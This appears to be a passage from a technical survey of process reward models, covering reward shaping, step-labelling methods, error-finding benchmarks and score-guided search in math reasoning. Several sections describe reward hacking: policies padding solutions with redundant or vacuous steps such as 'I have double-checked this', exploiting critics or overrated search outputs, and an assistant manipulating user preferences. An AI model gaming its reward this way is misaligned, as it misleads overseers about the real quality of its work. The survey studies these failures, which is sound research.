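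It depends on the last row of the telescoping. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states, one worth 100 with a potential of 10 and one worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. If the end states keep their potentials, the policy maximizes its reward by ending in the worthless one for any discount factor above about 0.10. In the running example, keeping the final potentials would give totals of +0.25 and −0.25 instead of −0.70 for both, so the scoring model's score for the finished text would become part of the goal. Among wrong answers, the policy would earn the most by ending on the one the scoring model rates highest. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, which for a language model includes attempts cut off by a length limit.

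*Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the extra reward must use the same discount factor as the return. *SHAPE* (2026), which applies potentials to reasoning, uses a discount that depends on length to discourage verbosity. If such a discount appears only in the extra reward, the sum no longer telescopes. With a discount of 0.99, for example, each restatement at a potential of 0.95 would reduce the reward by about 0.01. This penalty may be a sensible way to favor short solutions, but it changes the goal.

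The potential should also stay fixed or change consistently. *Length Value Model* warns that the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential updated along with the policy, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* says that invariance survives such changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reconciles them with the condition that the potential added on arriving at a state must be the same one subtracted on leaving it. Scoring each whole rollout with a single version of the model meets this condition.

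Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form is safe without further assumptions about the task. Text generation has extra structure, such as never returning to an earlier state as the text grows, so other safe forms may exist for it.

With full returns, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as subtracting $\Phi(s_t)$ as a baseline, because the outcome reward and the remaining extra rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$. Shaping has no effect on GRPO if each rollout gets a single advantage based on its total reward, because every total in the group falls by the same 0.70 and so does the group mean.

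Adding the change in a step score to the reward differs materially from subtracting the score as a baseline only when training gives nearby rewards more weight than distant ones. Schulman and colleagues show that PPO does this when it computes advantages as sums of shaped rewards, with the critic as the potential and lambda as an additional discount. When lambda is below 1, the critic's values at later steps no longer fully cancel in the sum, so errors in those values can bias the policy gradient.

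The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping leaves the goal unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for methods that learn action values, shaping has the same effect as starting those values at the potential, and warned that a poor choice of potential can slow learning. Practical systems also depart from the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools by rewarding changes in whether the model would answer correctly if stopped at that point. The paper treats the theorem as support for the form of this reward rather than as a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalizes the result.

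### How far value functions resist reward hacking

Shan and colleagues' argument relies on the baseline proof, so it holds fully only at $\lambda = 1$. Below that, a policy can exploit the critic in a limited way. Suppose an attempt has reached an answer that is right 60% of the time, and the critic raises its prediction from 0.60 to 0.70 whenever the policy adds "I have double-checked this." At $\lambda = 0$, the sentence gets an advantage of +0.10 each time, although it does not change the answer. The average advantage at the end of the attempt is −0.10, but this applies to the decision to stop rather than the decision to write the sentence. At $\lambda = 1$, the sentence's advantage averages zero.

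Continuing to train the critic partly protects against this. The critic is trained on the results of the current policy's attempts, so as the sentence becomes common and only 60% of the attempts containing it succeed, the critic's estimate falls. A fixed process reward model isn't corrected this way. How well this works depends on whether the critic learns faster than the policy finds new errors, which the baseline proof doesn't show.

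The protection disappears if the critic's output becomes the reward, as in RFPO, which a later section covers. Even perfectly accurate values reward padding if training adds them up. In the rollout ending at 47, the values after the four steps sum to 2.95, and every restatement adds another 0.95, just as with a process reward model. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded policies with action values, the policies learned to rephrase the question. Using only the critic's score for the finished text avoids the padding, but then the reward includes no check that the answer is right.

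A baseline also preserves any flaw in the outcome reward. If a checker accepts a bad answer, an accurate critic will predict a high reward for text that leads to it. Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five updates after their checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct.

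## How process reward models are trained and how well they judge steps

A process reward model is usually a language model that developers fine-tune on solutions with labelled steps. They either replace its output layer with one that produces a single number or train it to write a verdict after each step. If good steps have the label 1 and bad steps 0, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)\right]$$

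where $y_k$ is the label of step $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's score for it, between 0 and 1. On average the loss is lowest when the score equals the share of similar steps that have the label 1. The model therefore learns whatever the labels measure. Random labelling mistakes make its scores less precise, while systematic ones become part of what it learns. The labels can come from final answers, from people, from sampled completions or from another language model.

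### Labels implied by final answers

The method that takes the least labeling work gives every step the label of the finished solution, so it needs only an answer key. In the running example, all four steps of the rollout that ends at 47 get a 1, including the false total, while all three steps of the rollout that stops at 53 get a 0, including the two correct counts. Over many solutions these labeling errors partly average out, and the model learns how often similar text leads to a right answer.

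In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early model of this kind, which they called a verifier. They wrote the GSM8K problems for this work, fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to solve them, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained the verifier, which they described as a token-level value function, to predict after every token whether the final answer would be right. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and kept the best. This improved accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

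A verifier that made only one prediction, at the end of the solution, learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and one that predicted after every token overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting throughout the solution encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. Other results suggest that its checking was still shallow. A small verifier worked well with a large solver, which they took as a sign that it relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also fell when the verifier chose from more than about 400 solutions, probably because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it rated highly.

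### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with outcome labels on GSM8K. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. Earlier steps counted as correct and all later ones as wrong. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because annotators were unreliable or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

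The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which people find a mistake in the reasoning.

| Method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then selection with an outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
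| Imitation, then selection with a process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. Using a reward model to select solutions reduced both wrong answers and faulty reasoning. It made little difference whether the reward model was trained on step labels or outcomes, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the annotators' disagreement. The process reward model also started from the outcome model's parameters because there were so few human labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of those labels.

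The results were similar partly because the outcome reward model had learned something close to step correctness. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the final answer. They warned that this might not hold in other domains, because in simple arithmetic problems a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

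Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. Their 800,000 labels, released as PRM800K, covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They were shown the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favor one approach.

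Human labels are expensive, so the researchers mostly had people label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the latest process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them at random.

The process reward model then chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and chose correctly 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

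The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so these results do not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they used their large process reward model instead of human labellers to produce both step labels and outcome labels for the same solutions. Step labels worked better at every quantity of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than checking the final answer, so part of the outcome reward model's disadvantage came from solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. They attributed the similar results for the two methods in the earlier DeepMind study to the quantity of data, since in their own data a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels.

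### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Both teams also had a safety reason for labelling steps. A system trained only on outcomes may achieve them in ways that people would reject. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to steer its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, because this raises their reported satisfaction. If people instead judge each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for changing a user's preferences later.

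Lightman and colleagues argued that step labels directly reward reasoning that people endorse and are more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which is known as an alignment tax. Step labels improved accuracy in their experiments, so the researchers called the tax negative and hoped this would encourage adoption. However, they studied only the reward model and did not use it to train a policy.

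Uesato and colleagues noted two limits to the argument. A model's written reasoning may not represent the computation that produces its answer. Mathematics is also a favorable case, because bad reasoning there usually leads to worse answers, whereas in other settings manipulating a user may improve the measured outcome.

The safety argument also depends on how steps are labeled. If a step is labeled good because completions from it reach the right answer, the reward is still based on outcomes, and no person has endorsed the reasoning.

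### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with sampled completions in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. For each step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that point. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if at least one does. With eight completions per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

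In one study, researchers compared step labels derived from sampled completions with their own marks on 160 GSM8K steps. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, hard labels matched their marks 86% of the time. This is weak evidence about the training data, because they labeled that data with a 7-billion-parameter model and included harder problems. Accuracy fell when they sampled more completions, and they suspected false positives were the cause.

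An example from Uesato and colleagues shows how a false positive can arise. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly finds that he uses 6 a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, the right answer. Completions from that nonsensical statement would probably do the same multiplication, so the step would get the label 1.

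Listing all 53 integers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 is a sound plan, but it gets the label 0, a false negative, if a weak completer makes a mistake in the list on every attempt.

More completions reduce false negatives but increase false positives. Suppose completions from a false step succeed 10% of the time and completions from a sound but difficult step succeed 5% of the time. The hard-label rule then makes these mistakes:

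| Completions per step | False step labelled correct | Sound step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correct steps so that a solution reaches the right answer exactly when all its steps are correct. Under this definition, any step in a successful solution is correct, so the hard-label rule would be exact. The rollout that ends at 47 does not fit the definition, because it succeeds despite a false step. If a model can repair its mistakes, almost any step could be part of a successful solution.

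Requiring more completions to succeed would reduce false positives, but when Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tried this, their models got worse as the threshold rose. Evidence on soft labels is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no substantial difference between soft and hard labels, while Zhang and colleagues got much better results from hard labels once they had filtered their data. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that soft labels did better, with 70.1% accuracy on individual steps compared with 63.3% for hard labels. These studies used different data and tests, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

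Monte Carlo labels are cheaper than human ones but still take a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues at Google reduced it with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It completes the solution eight times from the midpoint. If any completion reaches the right answer, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For a solution of 16 steps, this takes 32 completions, while checking every step takes 128. OmegaPRM also stores the completions and searches them for errors, favoring those that went wrong from a promising position. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step.

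The search finds the first error only if that error makes success impossible. In the rollout that stops at 53, at least one of eight completions from the false total almost certainly reaches 47, so the search places the error at a later step.

Process reward models trained on these automatic labels were useful for choosing answers. Given 256 solutions per problem from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, *Math-Shepherd* chose correctly on 44.5% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the same problems from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain did not require a reward model, since majority voting alone over 64 solutions reached 67.2%.

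In both studies, automatic labels led to better choices than PRM800K did. This advantage may not come from more accurate labels, because PRM800K covers solutions written by a different model and the *Math-Shepherd* dataset was four times as large. Measuring accuracy requires testing the step judgments directly.

### Testing whether models can find errors

The benchmark *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error, if any, in each solution. Three annotators had to agree, and if the first three did not, the researchers asked up to two more. They discarded about 30% of the solutions they had annotated, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept,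 the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%, even with reference solutions to consult. Human step labels are therefore also unreliable on hard problems, and the benchmark leaves out many of the most disputed cases.

The annotations also show errors in many solutions that reach the correct final answer: 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This increase supports Uesato and colleagues' warning about generalizing from grade-school problems, and implies that labels based on final answers or completions become less reliable as problems get harder.

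ProcessBench scores a model on the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model that accepts everything gets zero. In the first tests, in December 2024, the *Math-Shepherd* model scored 31.5 and a model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. General language models prompted to find the first error did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9.

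### Labels from another language model

Those results suggested that a general language model could label training data. It reads the problem and solution and judges each step, which avoids sampling completions from every step. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and compared this method with the others by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests when the fine-tuned model chose among eight solutions.

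| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same solutions, so the difference between the two models trained on them comes from the labels. The Monte Carlo model rejected more than half of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect from false negatives in its labels, since completers often fail on problems that hard. The judge-trained model accepted almost every error-free solution but missed most errors. Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the least data, but they covered different solutions,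 so the labels may not be the only cause of the higher score.

Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the three models in reverse, but the differences are small, and none of the models beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a model scores worse when it correctly rejects flawed reasoning that reached the right answer. Tuning a process reward model for best-of-N may therefore turn it into an outcome reward model. In four open models that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest step score on the final step, which usually contains the answer.

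Judges and completions make mistakes for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods, keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, were trained on filtered data and scored 73.5 and 78.3 on the same benchmark. In Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, they located the error 56.0% and 64.5% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the *Math-Shepherd* model.

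The filter would discard the rollout that ends at 47 because a good judge marks step 3 as wrong, while completions from that step often succeed and so indicate no error. The filter removes mislabelled steps, but it probably also removes many solutions in which the model corrects itself.

Models trained only on outcomes were worse at judging steps. The two versions of EurusPRM, which derive step scores from such a model, scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 38.9 when Zhang and colleagues used it to rate each partial solution. This was higher than the scores of several process reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels.

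### Which errors process reward models miss

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test models on specific kinds of error. They started from fully correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o introduce flaws, such as circular arguments, missing conditions and contradictions between steps. Another category contains alternative correct solutions, to check that models accept them. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

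On a combined score where random guessing gets 50, people scored 83.8. The best of 25 models in early 2025, an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, just ahead of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model at 68.2. Many process reward models labeled nearly every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, identified 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of incorrect ones.

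Redundancy was especially hard to detect. Qwen's model averaged 73.9 on categories about false or inconsistent statements but only 50.4 on redundant steps, about the same as guessing. This is because it was trained on correctness labels, which do not penalize a step for restating an earlier one. A policy can exploit this weakness to collect reward by padding its solutions with true but useless steps.

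Song and colleagues also found almost no relationship between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy across seven process reward models. The *Math-Shepherd* model scored 47.0 on PRMBench and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.5, yet their best-of-8 accuracies were 74.3% and 73.4%. The comparison could hardly detect a relationship, because it covered only seven models and their best-of-8 accuracies differed by less than three points. It does show that a large difference in how well models find errors may have little effect on how well they choose answers.

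### Reasoning before judging and larger models

The process reward models above read a solution once and output a score for each step, so each judgment takes a fixed amount of computation. *GenPRM* (2025) instead presents a model that writes out its reasoning about a step and checks it by running code before judging the step. This model outperformed earlier process reward models on ProcessBench, and its performance improved with more computation per judgment. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) similarly builds judges from models trained to reason at length, and extends their reasoning to make the checks longer. The high ProcessBench score of o1-mini had already suggested that reasoning helps with this task. However, generating text for every judgment takes substantial computation when a system needs scores for many steps of many solutions.

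Another way to use more computation is to make the reward model larger. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) compares process reward models built on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose quickly among the smaller sizes and more slowly among the larger ones. *DRT* (2026), which covers reasoning about images as well as text, reports a similar pattern when the reward model is used to train a policy. Policies trained with reward models of at least 14 billion parameters scored within one point of the policy trained with the largest, which had 235 billion, though the largest led to the shortest solutions. These reward models had reference steps to compare with, which makes judging easier, so smaller models may not do as well without them.

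More training data may help some uses of a process reward model and not others. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) adds outcome labels to a fixed set of step labels. Increasing the ratio of outcome data to step data from 1:1 to 9:1 raised accuracy from about 69% to over 72% in beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. Policies trained with the model improved from about 63.2% to 65.8%, while ProcessBench and best-of-N results barely changed. This may be because outcome labels mainly teach a model to predict success, which matters more for guiding unfinished solutions than for finding errors.

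### Long reasoning that backtracks

Most of this evidence comes from short solutions. Solutions average between five and nine steps in ProcessBench and about 13 in PRMBench. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens, try several approaches and abandon most of them. Every labelling method is harder to apply to such text.

Human labellers and language-model judges need a rule for labelling the steps that follow an error. Zheng and colleagues avoided needing one by marking only the earliest error. In a long attempt, however, the first error may occur in an approach that the model soon abandons, and the steps that determine the answer may all come later. If a process reward model is trained only on text up to the first error, its training data contains no examples of recovery. This may be why the open models that Yang and colleagues tested rejected so many solutions in which the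 model writing the solution had corrected its own mistake.

Dividing the text into steps is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that line breaks produced steps of very uneven size, even in short solutions, so they had a language model divide the text again. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting solutions into pieces of roughly equal length, regardless of meaning. Such pieces work for Monte Carlo labels but not for judging whether a step is correct, which requires complete claims.

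Monte Carlo labels need no rule about recovery, but producing them for long attempts takes a lot of compute. For a 23,000-token attempt with 200 steps, eight completions per step come to roughly 18 million tokens if each completion is about as long as the text it replaces. Binary search would reduce this to under a million, but it relies on errors being irreversible, and a model that backtracks often reverses them. Hard labels also provide little information about such a model. If it usually recovers from dead ends, at least one of the eight completions will succeed from almost every step, so nearly all the labels will be 1.

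## Choosing and searching among solutions with step scores

Step scores can be used without changing the policy. They can rank finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues' process reward model did when it beat majority voting on MATH, or guide a search that drops weak partial solutions and extends better ones.

### From step scores to a choice of answer

Ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one score. The usual choices are the product, the minimum and the last score. The table shows the results of each rule for three solutions of the running example. Correct steps have a correctness score of 0.95 and false steps have 0.05. The value scores are the illustrative ones used earlier.

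| Solution | Scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the overlap at once and reaches 47 | Correctness: 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Writes 53, then corrects it to 47 | Correctness: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Stops at 53 | Correctness: 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Subtracts the overlap at once and reaches 47 | Value: 0.75, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
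| Writes 53, then corrects it to 47 | Value: 0.75, 0.80, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Stops at 53 | Value: 0.75, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The product ranks the corrected solution slightly below the wrong one, because the correction adds another factor below 1. The minimum is the same for both. The last score distinguishes them, but it is reliable only if the model keeps scoring steps low after an error until the error is repaired. A model that judged each step in isolation would give a high last score to a solution that miscounts the multiples of 3 and then does the addition correctly.

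Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, got the best results when they judged each solution by the score of its last step. Their process reward model was trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, so its scores estimated values. A process reward model used this way works as an outcome reward model, but theirs chose better than an outcome reward model built on the same base model. They suggest that the step labels mainly helped the network learn useful internal features.

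The rule for combining step scores may matter less with other scoring models. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem on 23 mathematics test sets and ranked them with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Ranking by the last step's score gave 72.7% accuracy, by the minimum 72.2% and by the product 72.0%, and these differences were not significant. Ranking by the sum gave 67.6%, probably because a sum favors long solutions here as it does in training. Majority voting reached 71.4%, and at least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the best rule gained 1.3 of the 8.4 percentage points available above voting.

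A weighted majority vote combines the two methods. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose seven of ten solutions give 47 with scores near 0.8, two give 53 with scores near 0.4, and one gives 52 with a score of 0.97. Best-of-N picks 52, while the weighted vote picks 47 by a wide margin.

Scoring models often give high scores to rare mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found that the highest-scoring wrong solution to a question usually gave an answer that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. They attribute this to training data that covers only a narrow range of solutions, so a larger sample contains more kinds of mistake that the scoring model has never seen. As they drew more solutions, best-of-N switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than majority voting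 did. It also did worse than voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. When the policy is nearly always right, the vote is too, so a scoring model can correct few answers and is more likely to introduce errors.

Scoring takes computation as well, because most scoring models reread every solution. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) instead uses the internal activations that the policy already computed at the end of each step. Its scoring model has about 2 million parameters and learns from outcome labels alone. It matched or beat a text-reading model with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and mathematics test.

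### Step scores and outcome scores across 14 domains

Most evidence that process reward models choose better solutions than outcome reward models comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage holds in other domains. They trained four scoring models from the same base model. Two score directly, with one model scoring the whole solution and the other scoring each step. The other two write out a check before giving a verdict, one on the whole solution and the other on each step.

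As in earlier work, on mathematics with human step labels, the direct process model beat the direct outcome model, and the models that wrote out checks beat both. Lee and colleagues then used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 domains including law and health. On these questions, the direct process and outcome models performed about equally, and the process model that wrote out checks did worse. The outcome model that wrote out checks did best overall, with no notable loss in any domain.

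Their first explanation is length. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, wrongly giving one sound step a low score gives the whole solution a low score. Suppose a process reward model wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. It then accepts 82% of flawless ten-step solutions but only 36% of flawless 50-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that a process model's expected squared error in log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, under assumptions about how far errors at different steps can offset each other. Their bound for outcome models does not grow with length, but only because they assume that the spread of those models' errors has a limit that doesn't depend on length.

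The data support this explanation. As solutions got longer, both process models fell considerably behind the outcome models at judging whether the final answer was right. The effect on choosing among solutions was less consistent. Across domains, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the process model that wrote out checks, but −0.06 for the direct one. Both process models did badly on ProcessBench solutions that contain a false step but still reach the right answer. That test counted any solution with a correct final answer as correct, so it penalized models for correctly detecting the false step.

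Training data probably contributed too. The step labels outside mathematics came from a language model. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the direct process model got much worse. To train the models that wrote out checks, they kept only checks whose verdicts agreed with the labels. A step-by-step check of a long solution can disagree with the labels at many points, so this filter removed long solutions from the process model's training set. The process model generally improved least on majority voting in the domains with the largest resulting mismatch in length.

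These results are evidence against a general rule that step scores are better for choosing solutions, but they don't show how process models would perform in law or medicine with accurate step labels. Lee and colleagues still recommend a direct process model when solutions are short, labels are clean, and speed matters.

### Beam search

Beam search scores unfinished solutions. In the version that Snell and colleagues used, the policy generates $N$ first steps, the search keeps the $N/M$ that the scoring model rates highest, and the policy generates $M$ continuations of each. This brings the number of candidates back to $N$, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Here is a small example with $N = 4$, $M = 2$ and made-up scores.

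| Round | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "There are 33 multiples of 3" (0.75); "The range contains 100 integers" (0.70) | The plan to list the integers divisible by neither number (0.30); "There are 34 multiples of 3" (0.25) |
| 2 | First survivor, then "There are 20 multiples of 5" (0.80); second survivor, then "33 are multiples of 3" (0.75) | First survivor, then "There are 25 multiples of 5" (0.20); second survivor, then "Half are even, so 50 remain" (0.10) |
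| 3 | First survivor, then "6 numbers are in both counts" (0.93); second survivor, then "20 are multiples of 5" (0.80) | "So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53", written after each survivor (0.45 both times) |

The first survivor then needs only the subtraction to reach 47. The search generated four steps per round, so it used about as many tokens as four separate solutions. Best-of-4 would have completed all four first steps from round 1, including the two weak ones. But on a problem this easy, at least one of those four solutions would have reached 47 about 96% of the time. Search can help more on problems where few complete solutions succeed.

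The search requires an estimate of each partial solution's chance of success. With correctness scores, the listing plan would tie with the two survivors of round 1 because it is valid, and the search might use half its computation on a plan that this policy usually fails to carry out. Someone looking for mistakes needs correctness scores instead. The valid listing plan has a lower value (0.30) than the false total of 53 (0.45), so value scores would point to the wrong step.

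### When guided search beats best-of-N

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2024, using Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. A process reward model trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset, so they trained their own on PaLM 2's solutions, with 16 completions per step.

With few samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the number of samples grew toward 256, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search continues each candidate for up to three more steps and uses the score at the end of that continuation. It generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of computation, even though looking ahead should give better value estimates.

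Question difficulty explained much of the pattern. Beam search got worse with more computation on the easier questions but consistently beat best-of-N on moderately hard ones. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Snell and colleagues attribute the declines to over-optimization, meaning that a stronger search finds more text that the scoring model overrates. This is a form of reward hacking that happens during search, without any training. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long.

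Choosing the method by question difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) similarly found that the best method depends on the policy, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

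Later results for beam search are mixed. On MATH, Li and colleagues found that beam search reached 73% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 64% for majority voting. With Llama-3.1-8B, beam search reached 56% and majority voting 57%. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, increasing the expansion width from 4 to 12 raised beam search accuracy on 500 MATH problems only from 68.8% to 70.0%. Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference across their 23 test sets between beam search, at about 72%, and best-of-N, although beam search generated considerably more tokens.

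Cinquin and colleagues blame poor value estimates early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since even a perfect value function predicts the result less well before the policy has made its important choices. The scoring model was also poorly suited to search, which needs an estimate of the chance of success, because Qwen's developers had filtered its training data to make it judge correctness.

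Small errors in step scores can also compound, because each choice determines which continuations the search can reach. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that a form of backtracking can limit this. The method, based on a sampling technique from theoretical computer science, occasionally erases tokens and generates them again, so it can undo choices caused by early scoring errors.

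### Value-guided search on long reasoning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted beam search to models that write thousands of tokens. To avoid defining steps or sampling several completions from each, they took long solutions to about 45,000 problems, cut them at random points, and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, finish each one once. They used the resulting 2.5 million attempts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter value model to predict, at every token of the completion, whether the attempt would end correctly, end incorrectly or reach the length limit.

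During the search, the policy writes two 4,096-token continuations of each partial solution, and the search keeps the half that the value model scores higher. A weighted majority vote then chooses among the finished solutions. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The budget is the number of full-length solutions that could be generated with roughly the same compute.

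| Policy | Budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest policy, a weighted vote without search scored 43.2%, so 3.5 of the 6 points came from weighting the vote and 2.5 from the search. Searching with the *Math-Shepherd* and Qwen process reward models scored only 41.6% and 40.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, search with the value model had a small advantage over voting, but on AIME 2025 it scored 59.6% and voting scored 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the small model's completions, and they recommend retraining the value model for stronger policies.

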